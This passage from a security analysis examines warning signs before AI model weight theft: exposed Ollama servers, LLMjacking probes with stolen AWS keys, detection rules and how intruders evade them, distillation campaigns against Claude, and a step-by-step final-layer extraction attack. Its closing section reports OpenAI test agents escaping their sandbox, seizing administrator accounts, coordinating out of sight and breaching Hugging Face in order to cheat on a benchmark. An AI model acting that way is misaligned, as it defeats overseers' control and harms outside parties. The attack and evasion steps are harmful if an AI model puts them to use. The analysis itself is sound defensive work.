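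The snapshots are the better guide to how many servers a thief could reach today. The index behind Hou and colleagues' figure, which also looks like a snapshot, may have kept many dead entries, since Xu and colleagues never found more than 16,821 servers on any one day that April. A quarter of the addresses in Xu and colleagues' study appeared on only one day. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* similarly describes a lasting core of about 23,000 machines and many others that come and go. Even the snapshot counts may be too high. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports that more than half of the open Ollama servers it found were in a single Amazon network, and some of those may have been honeypots.

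Few of the real servers are likely to hold anything secret. The model that Xu and colleagues saw most often was a public one of only 271 megabytes, and SentinelLABS found that three public families, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, were the most common by every count it made. But Xu and colleagues also recorded 26,087 different model names over the year, and some may refer to versions that a company trained further on its own data and never published. Such a model is worth much less than a frontier model, but its weights are private, and a thief who listed the server's models would see it.

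The owner would have very little time to react. A model with eight billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up about 4 gigabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can send that in about half a minute, compared with the three and a half hours Larkspur's thief needed. With files this small, only an automatic block could act after a stranger lists the models and before the weights are stolen.

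Elzer and colleagues' honeypots received about 164,000 requests for the list of models but only 24 `push` requests, which upload a model, from 12 addresses. None of the 24 named a real model. They contained file paths or outside web addresses, which visitors used to test for known flaws. A thief would probably also need the `copy` command to rename the model before uploading it, because Ollama takes an upload's destination from the model's name. `copy` was the only available command that nobody used. Visitors sent 3,832 requests to download models onto the honeypots, which suggests that they wanted to use the computers more than they wanted anything stored on them.

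This is the most direct evidence in any of these studies that people who list models on open servers rarely go on to take them. It is still weak evidence about private weights, because the honeypots listed only models that anyone can download. A better test would be a honeypot that listed what appeared to be a company's unpublished model.

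## Cloud incident reports: testing what a stolen credential can do

The strangers in the honeypot logs had no credentials, or made-up ones. An intruder with a working key to a company's cloud account is more serious, and security companies have published a good number of such cases since 2024. Most of the intruders wanted to run AI models at the victim's expense. They usually tested the key first, and the cloud logged the tests, which gave between a few seconds and about six weeks of warning.

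### Keys, permissions and audit logs

The best-documented cases happened on Amazon Web Services (AWS). An AWS access key consists of an identifier and a secret. A long-term key works until someone cancels it, and its identifier starts with AKIA. A temporary key expires on its own, and its identifier starts with ASIA (CraftedSignal, 2026), so a log shows which kind someone used.

Each key belongs to an identity in the account, and the account's owner decides what that identity may do. The key doesn't show those permissions, so intruders probe to find out whether it gives access to one folder or the whole company.

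When a customer calls a model through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models from Anthropic and other developers, the AWS audit log (CloudTrail) records the call but not the prompt or the answer. Customers must turn on a second log to record those. *When AI Gets Hijacked*, an account by the security company Permiso of several LLMjacking cases in 2024, reports that none of the affected clients had done so.

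### A request that is meant to fail

Brucato (2024), writing for the cloud security company Sysdig, gave the first account of the practice in *LLMjacking*. The intruders had stolen cloud credentials from a server running outdated website software. Their script could check keys for ten AI services without sending any real prompts. On Bedrock, it called Claude with the maximum answer length set to minus one token.

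No model can write an answer of that length, so the request was bound to fail, and the intruders wanted to see which error AWS returned. "Access denied" would have meant that the key couldn't use the model, or that nobody had enabled the model for that account. A "validation" error means that the contents of the request are invalid, in this case because the length must be between one and a million. AWS returns that error only after a request has passed the permission check, so the intruders learned, without generating any text, that the key worked and the model was available.

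They also checked whether the second log, which records prompts, was on. Their script referred to a program that pools stolen keys and rejects any key whose owner logs prompts, so turning on prompt logging may deter some LLMjackers.

Put together from the reports since then, the usual sequence is:

1. find out whose key it is, or how much the account spends;
2. list the available models, or simply try one;
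3. check whether the account logs prompts;
4. send a trial request and read the result;
5. apply for access to models the account hasn't enabled;
6. use the models heavily, or sell the access.

Few intruders take every step. *LLMjacking*, a later Sysdig article (Morin, 2026), describes a shift from using models the victim had already enabled to enabling new ones. This adds step five, which leaves a few more entries in the audit log.

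The last step can be very expensive. Brucato's often-repeated figure of $46,000 a day is a worst case that assumes the intruder uses half a million tokens a minute in each of four regions around the clock. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) has since reported actual fraudulent charges of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) puts the largest at $1 million.

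### Forty days, half an hour, eight minutes

Permiso measured the longest interval between testing and heavy use. It set up an AWS account with prompt logging on, and on 25 June 2024 posted a key to the account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Within minutes, strangers were trying the key on Bedrock. Over the next six weeks, visitors from twelve networks sent nine kinds of request to the service. On 5 August one of them began using it far more heavily, and in two days models on the account answered more than 75,000 requests, almost all of them for a sexual role-play chat service. AWS stepped in about 35 hours after the jump in use and 42 days after the first misuse.

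That is a lead time of roughly 40 days, but the heavy user may not have been among the first people to test the key, in which case the probe and the abuse came from different people. AWS had also sent a warning before the probes began. It noticed the exposed key on the day Permiso posted it and sent an email suggesting what to do. A real owner who read the email could have cancelled the key that afternoon. On 1 August AWS also put the key under a quarantine policy, but at the time the policy didn't block anything in Bedrock. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*, published two years later, notes that quarantined keys can still be used to do a good deal of damage.

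Wiz's *New Developments in LLM Hijacking Activity* describes a much more conspicuous intruder, code-named JINX-2401. In November 2024 the intruder tried and failed to call Claude models through several companies' accounts. In one account the stolen key had administrator rights, so the intruder created a new user with permission to use Bedrock, gave it a web login and applied for access to the models. AWS refused because the company had set organisation-wide limits that override even an administrator's permissions. The intruder created two more users and tried again. The addresses Wiz lists were active for about 45 minutes on 25 November and half an hour the next day.

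The limits stopped the abuse and also prolonged the stage in which the intruder's activity was easier to notice. Without them, the calls might have worked on the first or second attempt, leaving much less to detect.

The fastest well-documented case dates from 28 November 2025. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an intruder who found a key in a public storage bucket that held data for an AI application. With the key, the intruder could read settings across most of the account and change the code of small programs that ran there. The intruder looked through more than ten services, then rewrote one of those programs, which ran with administrator rights, to issue a new administrator key. The intruder needed three versions of the code, and the whole sequence took eight minutes.

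Brucato and Clark think a language model wrote much of the code and made some of the decisions. Their evidence is the speed of the intrusion, the comments in the code, the code's thorough error handling, and attempts to enter accounts whose numbers look invented, such as 123456789012. The intruder changed IP address with every request and used 19 identities, so an alarm that tracks each address or identity separately would have recorded only fragments of the intrusion.

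Rescana's *AI-Powered Intrusion Achieves Full Admin Access in 8 Minutes*, a second-hand reconstruction, places a failed attempt at administrator roles within the first six minutes. If that is right, a defender who saw the refusals immediately had about two minutes' warning before the intruder gained full administrator access. An alert within half an hour, OpenAI's target when monitoring its own models, would have come far too late to protect the administrator account. It might still have come in time to protect a file of several terabytes, which the thief would have had to find and copy.

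Intruders don't always need to expand a stolen key's permissions. Ahmed (2026), in *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack*, describes a case reported by the security company Fortinet in which the leaked key already had administrator rights. The intruders used it to subscribe to models and run them.

### How soon someone tests a leaked key

Several security companies have leaked keys on purpose and timed how long it took for someone to use them. *Practical Lessons from Cloud Secret Exploitation* (Carpenter, 2023) presents results from Orca Security, which left keys in many places. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports a test by Cybenari. *LLMjacking in the Wild* (Cabra) describes an experiment in which Entro Labs posted working keys on GitHub, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of attacks, published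 a similar test.

| Source | Where the key was | Time to first use |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | GitHub | 2 minutes |
| Carpenter | An AWS storage bucket | 8 hours |
| ThreatDown | GitHub | 127 seconds |
| Permiso | GitHub | Within minutes |
| Cabra | GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit | 17 minutes on average, 9 at the fastest |
| SANS Internet Storm Center | GitHub | Within minutes |

The short times mostly come from GitHub, which bots watch continuously. Keys left elsewhere can go unused for much longer, and on several of Orca's fake servers nobody used the key.

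A thief may test a stolen key within seconds of collecting it. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes honeypots that hand out decoy AWS keys, each of which raises an alert when used. On 29 August 2026, a machine in Tokyo collected 17 sets of keys. Ten seconds later it was calling the cheapest text model on Bedrock, and AWS refused all 19 calls. Another machine did the same on 3 September, also ten seconds after collecting keys.

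The first use of a leaked key isn't always hostile. Almost all the early attempts on the GitHub keys in the SANS test came from a single company. Security firms also test leaked keys for their own research, and their tests look a lot like an intruder's. On 10 August 2026, Truffle Security tried 10,616 leaked AWS keys and looked up each one's permissions, budget and recent spending (*768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*). In an owner's audit log, those lookups would look like typical permission probing.

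Truffle's results also suggest that owners often miss the earliest warning, which is the leak itself. Of the keys it tested, 88 percent still worked, and 768 gave full control of a company's account. The median working key was five years old. *Keys on Doormats* (2026), a study of credentials exposed on websites, also found 1,748 that worked, more than 16 percent of them for AWS.

The first requests in Entro's experiment varied. One visitor looked up the account's spending, and another checked nine times in a row whether models were available. Nobody asked AWS whose key it was. Cabra suspects that intruders now avoid that request because defenders watch for it. But it was the most common request in Orca's test, and McCloskey's analysis for the monitoring company Datadog, *Beyond valid credentials* (2026), describes a checking script from 2026 that makes it first, so an alarm for it would still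 catch some intruders.

### One detection rule, line by line

Companies that want to catch this behaviour can use ready-made rules. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* (2026) is a good example because Elastic, a maker of log-search software, publishes the full text. The rule raises an alert when all of these are true:

- a long-term key successfully lists Bedrock's models;
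- the same key successfully calls a model;
- the call comes within 15 minutes of the listing.

Suppose the thief at Larkspur had been an LLMjacker. She lists the models at 2:10 and sends Claude a short greeting at 2:20. The rule runs every ten minutes, so the alert should appear by about 2:30, plus the time the log takes to arrive. By then the abuse has begun, but it may have cost less than a cent.

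The rule assumes that most finished applications use temporary keys and are already set up to use a particular model, so it is unusual for someone to browse and then buy with a long-term key. The main innocent match, as Elastic acknowledges, is a developer trying Bedrock for the first time with a long-term key on a laptop. Elastic advises checking whether the key belongs to a known engineer at a familiar address. It labels the rule "low noise" but gives no count of alerts or false alarms. A research company where people try new models every week could see many false alarms.

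The published cases give a rough idea of what the rule misses. The answers in this table are inferred from the case descriptions, since nobody has reported running the rule on these logs.

| Case | Would the rule match? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sysdig's first case, 2024 | Not the test itself | The trial request failed on purpose |
| JINX-2401, 2024 | No | Every model call failed |
| The eight-minute case, 2025 | Perhaps | The intruder had 19 identities, and one long-term key would have to do both steps |
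| The script McCloskey analysed, 2026 | Yes, with a working long-term key | It lists the models, then sends a real prompt |
| hrbrmstr's decoys, 2026 | No | The keys were temporary, and the thief skipped the listing and got only refusals |

An attacker could also defeat the rule by waiting 16 minutes between the two steps. A newer kind of credential, the Bedrock API key, might evade it too, because the rule looks for identifiers that start with AKIA. AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock API keys* gives advice on monitoring these keys separately. Wiz's *A new type of long-lived key on AWS* notes that they work only with Bedrock. They therefore pose less risk to weights, because a thief couldn't use one to open a storage bucket.

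Permiso proposes signs that seem harder to confuse with ordinary work. Some requests, such as the check on whether a model is available and the application form for using it, normally come only from AWS's own web pages, so Permiso argues that they should never come from a long-term key. It doesn't say how often legitimate users send them that way, and JINX-2401 partly avoided this sign by creating a web login. Still, a request that almost no one legitimately sends with a long-term key is a much better basis for an alarm than one that every new developer makes.

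### When failed calls looked successful

Other rules detect failed calls. Brucato's 2024 article included one that raised a warning whenever a model call ended in a validation error. It would have caught the minus-one-token trick, but it would also have raised a warning when a programmer mistyped a setting.

Two months later, CloudTrail stopped logging the error. *Bedrock Slip* (Brucato, 2024) reports that Sysdig's last record of a failed call with that error code dates from 8 July 2024. After that, callers still received the error, but CloudTrail recorded their calls as if they had succeeded. Sysdig noticed on 16 July and told AWS the next day, and AWS reported a fix on 9 August.

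For up to a month, then, a rule that searched for validation errors would have found none, however many intruders were testing keys. Rules that looked only for successful calls would have mistaken failed tests for real use. Elastic's rule, which didn't exist yet, would have had this second problem. Nothing in the customer's own system had changed, so a security team could easily have taken the lack of errors as a sign that nobody was testing keys.

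Intruders can also make the same rule useless on their own. The script McCloskey analysed sends a valid prompt, the single word "ping", and limits the answer to four tokens. The call succeeds, so it produces no error, and it costs almost nothing. Comments in the code show that its author worked to avoid validation errors because they might make a usable model look unavailable. At least some LLMjackers have thus replaced the failing test call with a successful one that looks much like a developer's first experiment.

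### How much of this applies to weights

An attacker who uses stolen credentials to run Claude on Bedrock can't steal its weights, because the weight files stay on machines the customer can't access, even with full administrator rights over the account. The probes in these cases are therefore an early sign of a large bill, and detecting them at a company that only rents models gives almost no warning of weight theft.

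A company that trains its own models or adapts public ones, however, has the weights in its own cloud account. A thief there, like an LLMjacker, would not know what the stolen key allowed and would probably test it the same way. The thief would list the entries in the registry or the contents of storage buckets rather than Bedrock's models, and would try to read a file rather than send a trial prompt.

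The eight-minute intruder did some of this. Besides the models for rent, the intruder listed the account's custom models, along with its training jobs and other resources in SageMaker, the AWS service for training and running one's own models. After gaining administrator rights, the intruder took internal data from storage buckets, though Brucato and Clark don't report any model files among it. The intruder then called rented models and started an expensive GPU machine, so they may have had no particular interest in the custom models.

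A script that the intruder left in a bucket was meant to set up a machine for training, and one of its lines would have copied a saved model from a storage bucket onto that machine. This is weak evidence that the intruder planned to steal model weights. The line would run only if the file existed, and the script also tried to download training code from a web address that doesn't exist. A language model may have made up both the file and the address.

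Many leaked credentials could give a thief access to stored models. According to Briefly's *AI companies keep publishing private API keys to GitHub*, Wiz found that 65 percent of the companies on the Forbes AI 50 list had leaked working secrets on GitHub, and that some of the leaks could have exposed private models. Binarly's *Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (2026) confirmed 199 working credentials in public software packages, including 23 for Hugging Face, where companies store models, some of them private. Someone testing one of those 23 would be much closer to a weight file than someone calling Claude on Bedrock. Some thieves may not need to test a credential at all. The Cloud Security Alliance cites a 2025 finding by the security company Tenable that 14 percent of organisations using Bedrock hadn't explicitly blocked public access to at least one bucket of AI training data.

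Ready-made rules for this kind of search are beginning to appear. Datadog's *Amazon Bedrock discovery attempt by long term access key* covers refused attempts to discover training jobs as well as models. A refused attempt to discover training jobs should be more suspicious than a refusal on a rented model, because fewer people have a reason to look for them. How much more suspicious would depend on the company, and none of these reports counts how often a company's own researchers get the same refusals.

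The audit log is also less useful for detecting weight theft than for detecting misuse of rented models. CloudTrail records calls to Bedrock's models by default, which is why so many LLMjacking cases are known in such detail. It records reads of individual files in a storage bucket only if the customer turns that on and pays for it. With the default settings, the log would show a thief listing the buckets but not reading the weights.

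## AI providers' traffic records: what unusual query volume means

An AWS customer's audit log covers one company's account. The company that runs a model sees far more because it handles every customer's requests. In 2026, several providers published some of what they had found in this traffic, nearly all of it about distillation. The records are good evidence of how well a provider can spot unusual querying, but only indirect evidence about weight theft. A partial exception is a method that recovers a small part of a model's weights from its answers.

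### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges (prompts and their answers) with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers with large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

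Anthropic relied on more than the number of requests. Its example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any customer might send such a prompt, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

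Anthropic connected the accounts to particular companies using internet addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It says it has high confidence in these connections, but outsiders can't check them because the records are private. Anthropic also doesn't say how many innocent customers showed the same signs. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

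Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so in that sense the warning came in time. But a distiller takes a little with every answer, so there is no single moment of loss from which to measure lead time, and a provider can watch for a while before it acts. Anthropic did so, and its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) explains that it tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. That policy would be dangerous against a weight thief, who could take the whole model during a few more hours of watching.

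### What the US agencies added

The three US agencies' warning about distillation, advisory AA26-251A, came out on 8 September 2026. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It describes several routes to the American models:

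- the providers' own APIs (the interfaces through which programs send requests);
- cloud companies that offer the same models;
- aggregators, which pass requests on to many providers and strip out details about the sender;
- "transfer stations", a grey market of resellers that get around the ban on Chinese customers;
- premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among teams of developers.

When a provider blocked one route, the companies' software automatically switched to another. The companies also tested the answers to check whether a provider had started tampering with them.

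The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately hit their maximum usage, subscriptions used much more heavily than expected for their price, and individual accounts with as much traffic as an enterprise. They also want providers, cloud companies and aggregators to compare records, since each may see only part of a campaign. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists further signs from the advisory, including similar registration details, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic.

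Another recommendation is to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that ordinary customers flagged by mistake would also get worse answers and have no way to know. The tactic may not work for long against companies that test for tampering.

The advisory isn't fully independent of Anthropic's account. SecureWorld's summary includes MiniMax's switch within 24 hours and the networks of tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, both of which Anthropic had already made public. One passage lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out in August and September 2025. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain this, but the dates as printed can't be right. SecureWorld also points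 out that the agencies' claim that the Chinese government probably knew is an inference, and that they present no direct evidence for it.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry had already argued in July that the practice is widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). This argument addresses the complaint about distillation better than the complaint about fraudulent accounts. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, credited China's progress to self-reliance, though she hadn't read the reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against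 China* (2026). The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

### Why requests per account are a weak signal

A campaign's total query volume can be enormous even when each account's volume looks modest. Anthropic's September figures cover Xiaomi and Zhipu (the company that the agencies call Z.AI), and Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports Anthropic's figures for Alibaba. The averages in the last column are calculated from these figures.

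| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | About 26 |
| Zhipu, one operation | 10 days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 280, if it used only these accounts |

An ordinary person might send thirteen requests a day. Even 280 a day wouldn't be unusual for a programmer whose coding tool sends a request at every step.

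A distiller can avoid a per-account alarm by spreading its queries over many accounts. Suppose a provider has a million ordinary customers and flags any account that sends more than 1,000 requests in a day. A distiller wants a million answers in 20 days, or 50,000 a day. With a single account, it would trigger the alarm in about half an hour. With 2,500 accounts, each would send only 20 requests a day, and the alarm wouldn't go off. The provider could instead flag accounts that send 20 or more requests a day. But if one in ten ordinary customers sends that many, the alarm would flag 102,500 accounts, of which only 2.4 percent would be the distiller's.

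Now suppose the distiller paid for its accounts with 50 cards, so that each card covers 50 accounts. The provider searches for cards that each cover many accounts and finds 250, of which 50 belong to the distiller and 200 belong to ordinary companies that pay for many employees with one card. A person can check a list of 250 cards, and a fifth of them are the distiller's. If the provider also compares the prompts and finds the same few templates behind 50 of the cards, it can add up their traffic and treat it as one customer sending 50,000 requests a day.

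Linking accounts helps only while the distiller leaves something that connects them. In the example, using a separate payment card for each account would remove the link. Resellers pose a different problem because they mix distillation with requests from unrelated customers. Linking the accounts then identifies the reseller, but the provider still has to work out which customer is the distiller.

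### Traffic that comes from real users

In February the repeated prompts were one of Anthropic's best signs. By the summer some of the companies had started using their own customers' prompts, which don't repeat. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their users' requests to Claude, gave the users Claude's answers, and kept the exchanges for training. Xiaomi instead saved its users' sessions and replayed them through Claude later. Anthropic counted 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times what it had attributed to the company in February.

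Requests like these look like ordinary use because ordinary people wrote them, so a detector that searches for narrow topics and repeated templates should do worse on them. This is an inference, since Anthropic gives no detection rates for either kind of traffic. A detector can still look for links between accounts and any traces the relaying software leaves.

SenseTime left even less evidence in Anthropic's traffic records. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, who had collected them through applications and routing services. SenseTime didn't have to query Claude for that part of its data, so those exchanges appear in Anthropic's records only as other people's normal use.

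The companies also targeted Claude's hidden reasoning, which the model produces before its answer and Anthropic doesn't show in full. Claude's API returns a signature, a coded reference that lets a later request continue from the same reasoning. Moonshot saved signatures, opened new sessions, and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Anthropic's report is evidence that distillers have obtained full private reasoning. LawAI had argued in a legal commentary that there was no such evidence. Queries can evidently extract something a provider meant to keep secret, but the extracted reasoning is text, and nobody can run Claude from it.

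Anthropic then tightened its defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that this reduced the amount of harvested data by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a republished Reuters story, says the reduction was measured in reasoning tokens. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so some of the drop could be due to distillers becoming harder to detect.

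### How well detectors work

Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts the false positive rate of Anthropic's classifiers at under 0.1 percent. If that is a share of harmless requests, it may be low enough for detecting distillation. On a hypothetical service with 100 million harmless requests a day, a rate of 0.1 percent would flag 100,000 of them. DeepSeek alone sent about 860,000 exchanges a day in July, so if the classifiers caught most of those, most flagged requests would be distillation. Weight theft is so much rarer that, at the same error rate, false positives would far outnumber real cases. Anthropic may also block a legitimate request and still charge the customer for it.

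Researchers had tested detectors of this general kind years earlier, mostly on image classifiers, which are much smaller than language models. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) measured how far each new query lies from the most similar one the same client has already sent. For ordinary users, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. The extraction attacks of the time distorted the curve because they made new queries by slightly altering earlier ones. PRADA detected all of those attacks with no false positives.

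That perfect score depended on how the attackers behaved. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2020) found that a more realistic attacker could steal complex image models and evade the known defences. Zhang, Chen and Wagner (2021) then designed *SEAT*, which looks for accounts that send many pairs of similar queries, and tested it against attackers who knew about it. It raised their costs to between 3.8 and 16 times the original, a useful increase but one that a large company could afford.

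Detectors that examine the pattern of a client's queries also have a theoretical limit. Karchmer (2022) proved in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* that, assuming a certain problem in cryptography is hard, no efficient detector of this kind can both leave honest users alone and guarantee to stop every extraction attack, even for models as simple as small decision trees. A detector without that guarantee can still catch most real attackers, who may be careless or in a hurry.

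### When queries do recover weights

RAND's experts disagreed about whether anyone could extract a whole frontier model from its answers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, from their answers for under $20.

The method exploits the shape of that layer. A language model ends each step with an internal list of numbers, 1,024 of them in ada's case. The final layer multiplies that list by a large table of weights, W, to produce a score for each of about 50,000 possible tokens. The attack then goes as follows:

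1. Send more than 1,024 different prompts and collect all 50,000 scores for each.
2. Put the scores side by side in a table, Q. This equals W × H, where H holds the model's internal lists for those prompts.
3. Count how many columns of Q are independent of one another. However many prompts the attacker sends, the answer never exceeds 1,024, which gives away the size of the internal list.
4. Factor Q with a standard technique, singular value decomposition. The result is W × G, where G is an unknown square table.

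The attacker therefore gets the final layer up to the unknown mixing G, and would have to adjust the rest of the model to match before using that layer to run the model.

OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the few most likely of 50,000 tokens, but it let customers add a bias that made chosen tokens more likely. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push each token in turn into the top few, read off its probability, and subtracted the bias. Covering 50,000 tokens for each of 1,024 prompts, five tokens at a time, takes about ten million short requests. An account that worked through the entire vocabulary this way would look much stranger in a request log than a distiller's account. Detecting it seems feasible, although the attacker could spread these requests over many accounts too.

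"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) describes an attack that recovered GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension, the length of the list of numbers passed between its layers. The paper withholds that figure but estimates that extracting the model's whole final layer through API queries would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to make the attack harder. A slower version needs no returned probabilities, only the API setting that makes chosen tokens more or less likely, so hiding the probabilities makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

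The final layer is a very small part of a large model. In GPT-3, whose dimensions OpenAI published, it holds about 620 million of 175 billion weights, or a third of one percent. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), and estimated the size that Carlini and colleagues had withheld at about 4,096. The same three researchers tried to go slightly deeper in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025). They studied a further constraint, that all of a model's outputs lie on a high-dimensional ellipse. They could recover the ellipse from small models but judged this infeasible at commercial scale.

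Queries can be used to recover all the weights of a tiny network. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used about three million queries to extract a digit recogniser with 100,000 weights. Kimi K3 has 28 million times as many weights, and a commercial API reveals less about each answer than that attack required.

### Substitute, preparation or coincidence

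Heavy querying could be a substitute for stealing weights, a preparation for it, or nothing to do with it.

By far the best-supported interpretation is that companies use distillation as a substitute for stealing weights. The accused companies apparently trained models on what they collected, and they tried more than one source. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up on getting hacking skills from Claude Fable and moved to an older Claude model and a rival company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. Distillation is an imperfect substitute, though. The newsletter Interconnects argues that it helps a great deal with some skills and little with others, and that the three campaigns Anthropic described in February had very mixed effects. A company disappointed by distillation might still want the weights, so a campaign could be evidence of motive, but it wouldn't indicate when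 a theft might start or whether one ever would.

Querying a model offers limited help in preparing to steal its weights. A thief could compare models to decide which to steal, but that takes only a few hundred prompts. The final-layer method could reveal one dimension of the target, but so would the stolen files. In the campaigns that Anthropic and the agencies describe, the companies collected answers to train on, and neither Anthropic nor the agencies connect this to any attempt to steal the stored weights. The lack of a reported connection is limited evidence, because a provider might keep such an attempt secret. A proper test would start from known attempts to steal weights and check whether the same people had queried heavily beforehand.

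Much heavy querying is innocent or part of some other crime. eSecurity Planet warns that large business customers can produce some of the same signals as distillers, so volume alone proves little. Heavy use of a stolen API key can also look similar. No natural threshold separates these groups. Lawfare mentions that Google reported a distillation attack on Gemini with 100,000 queries, and a busy company could send that many in a day.

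A sudden rise in queries would therefore give a security team good reason to look for someone distilling the model or using a stolen API key, but very little reason to take its inference servers offline to protect the weights. Two much rarer patterns would justify more alarm: an account that applies the logit bias setting to each token in the vocabulary in turn, and accounts that collect weights hidden in the model's answers.

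## A documented intrusion: the warnings before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Logs help protect a system only if someone reads them, understands them and acts. The best public record of how this can fail comes from a breach in July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks on their own) escaped a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share AI models and data. Both companies later published much of what their monitoring had detected and when.

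The agents were trying to steal the answers to their test, not model weights. They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and the summary of its investigation, reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), concludes that they were trying to cheat.

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without the usual safety filters to measure the full extent of its models' abilities. The agents worked in sandboxes, or isolated virtual computers. They could fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory, and they used that service to get out to the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

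### Four warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes four occasions when the company's staff or tools detected something wrong. The last column counts from 11 July, when the agents first obtained secret credentials from Hugging Face's servers.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI did | Distance from the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use an improvised message board | Incident leaders still didn't know about the message board in July | 46 days before |
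| 27 June | A security tool flagged a port sweep | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | 14 days before |
| 5 July | An alert followed an Artifactory outage; responders found an intruder's account | Took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it, resumed tests on 7 July | 6 days before |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual requests involving Artifactory's identities | Began stopping the tests that day | 8 days after |

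The May lead time is even longer than the 40 days in Permiso's experiment with a leaked key, but the agents seen in May were doing unrelated work, and OpenAI has no evidence that what they did on Hugging Face's site on 26 May led to the breach. The connection is indirect. The research model behind the breach was in training while the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI also found that agents probed their surroundings more and more during one of the training runs that produced the model, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. If someone had closed the route in May, the model might not have learned to probe in this way. The May sighting was therefore a warning about how the model was developing more than about a particular break-in.

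The tool that raised the June alert had detected a port sweep, a common discovery technique that searches a network for machines that will accept a connection. The responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory both to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff then advised letting the run continue. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but they may have considered a port sweep normal for a hacking test.

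They may also have missed something worse on the evening of 26 June, when the agents made themselves administrators of Artifactory and created two accounts with administrator powers. OpenAI reports finding an unauthorised account only on 5 July, and only because the agents had used Artifactory so heavily that it failed. Intruders who put less load on the service might have kept their access much longer.

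Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a rebuilt Artifactory running about five and a half hours later. They removed the shared credential, fixed the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights, and reported it to Artifactory's maker. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rebuild also happened to erase the message board. The leaders of the response didn't know how much the agents had been coordinating, even though one team had seen the board in May and other responders had identified it in June.

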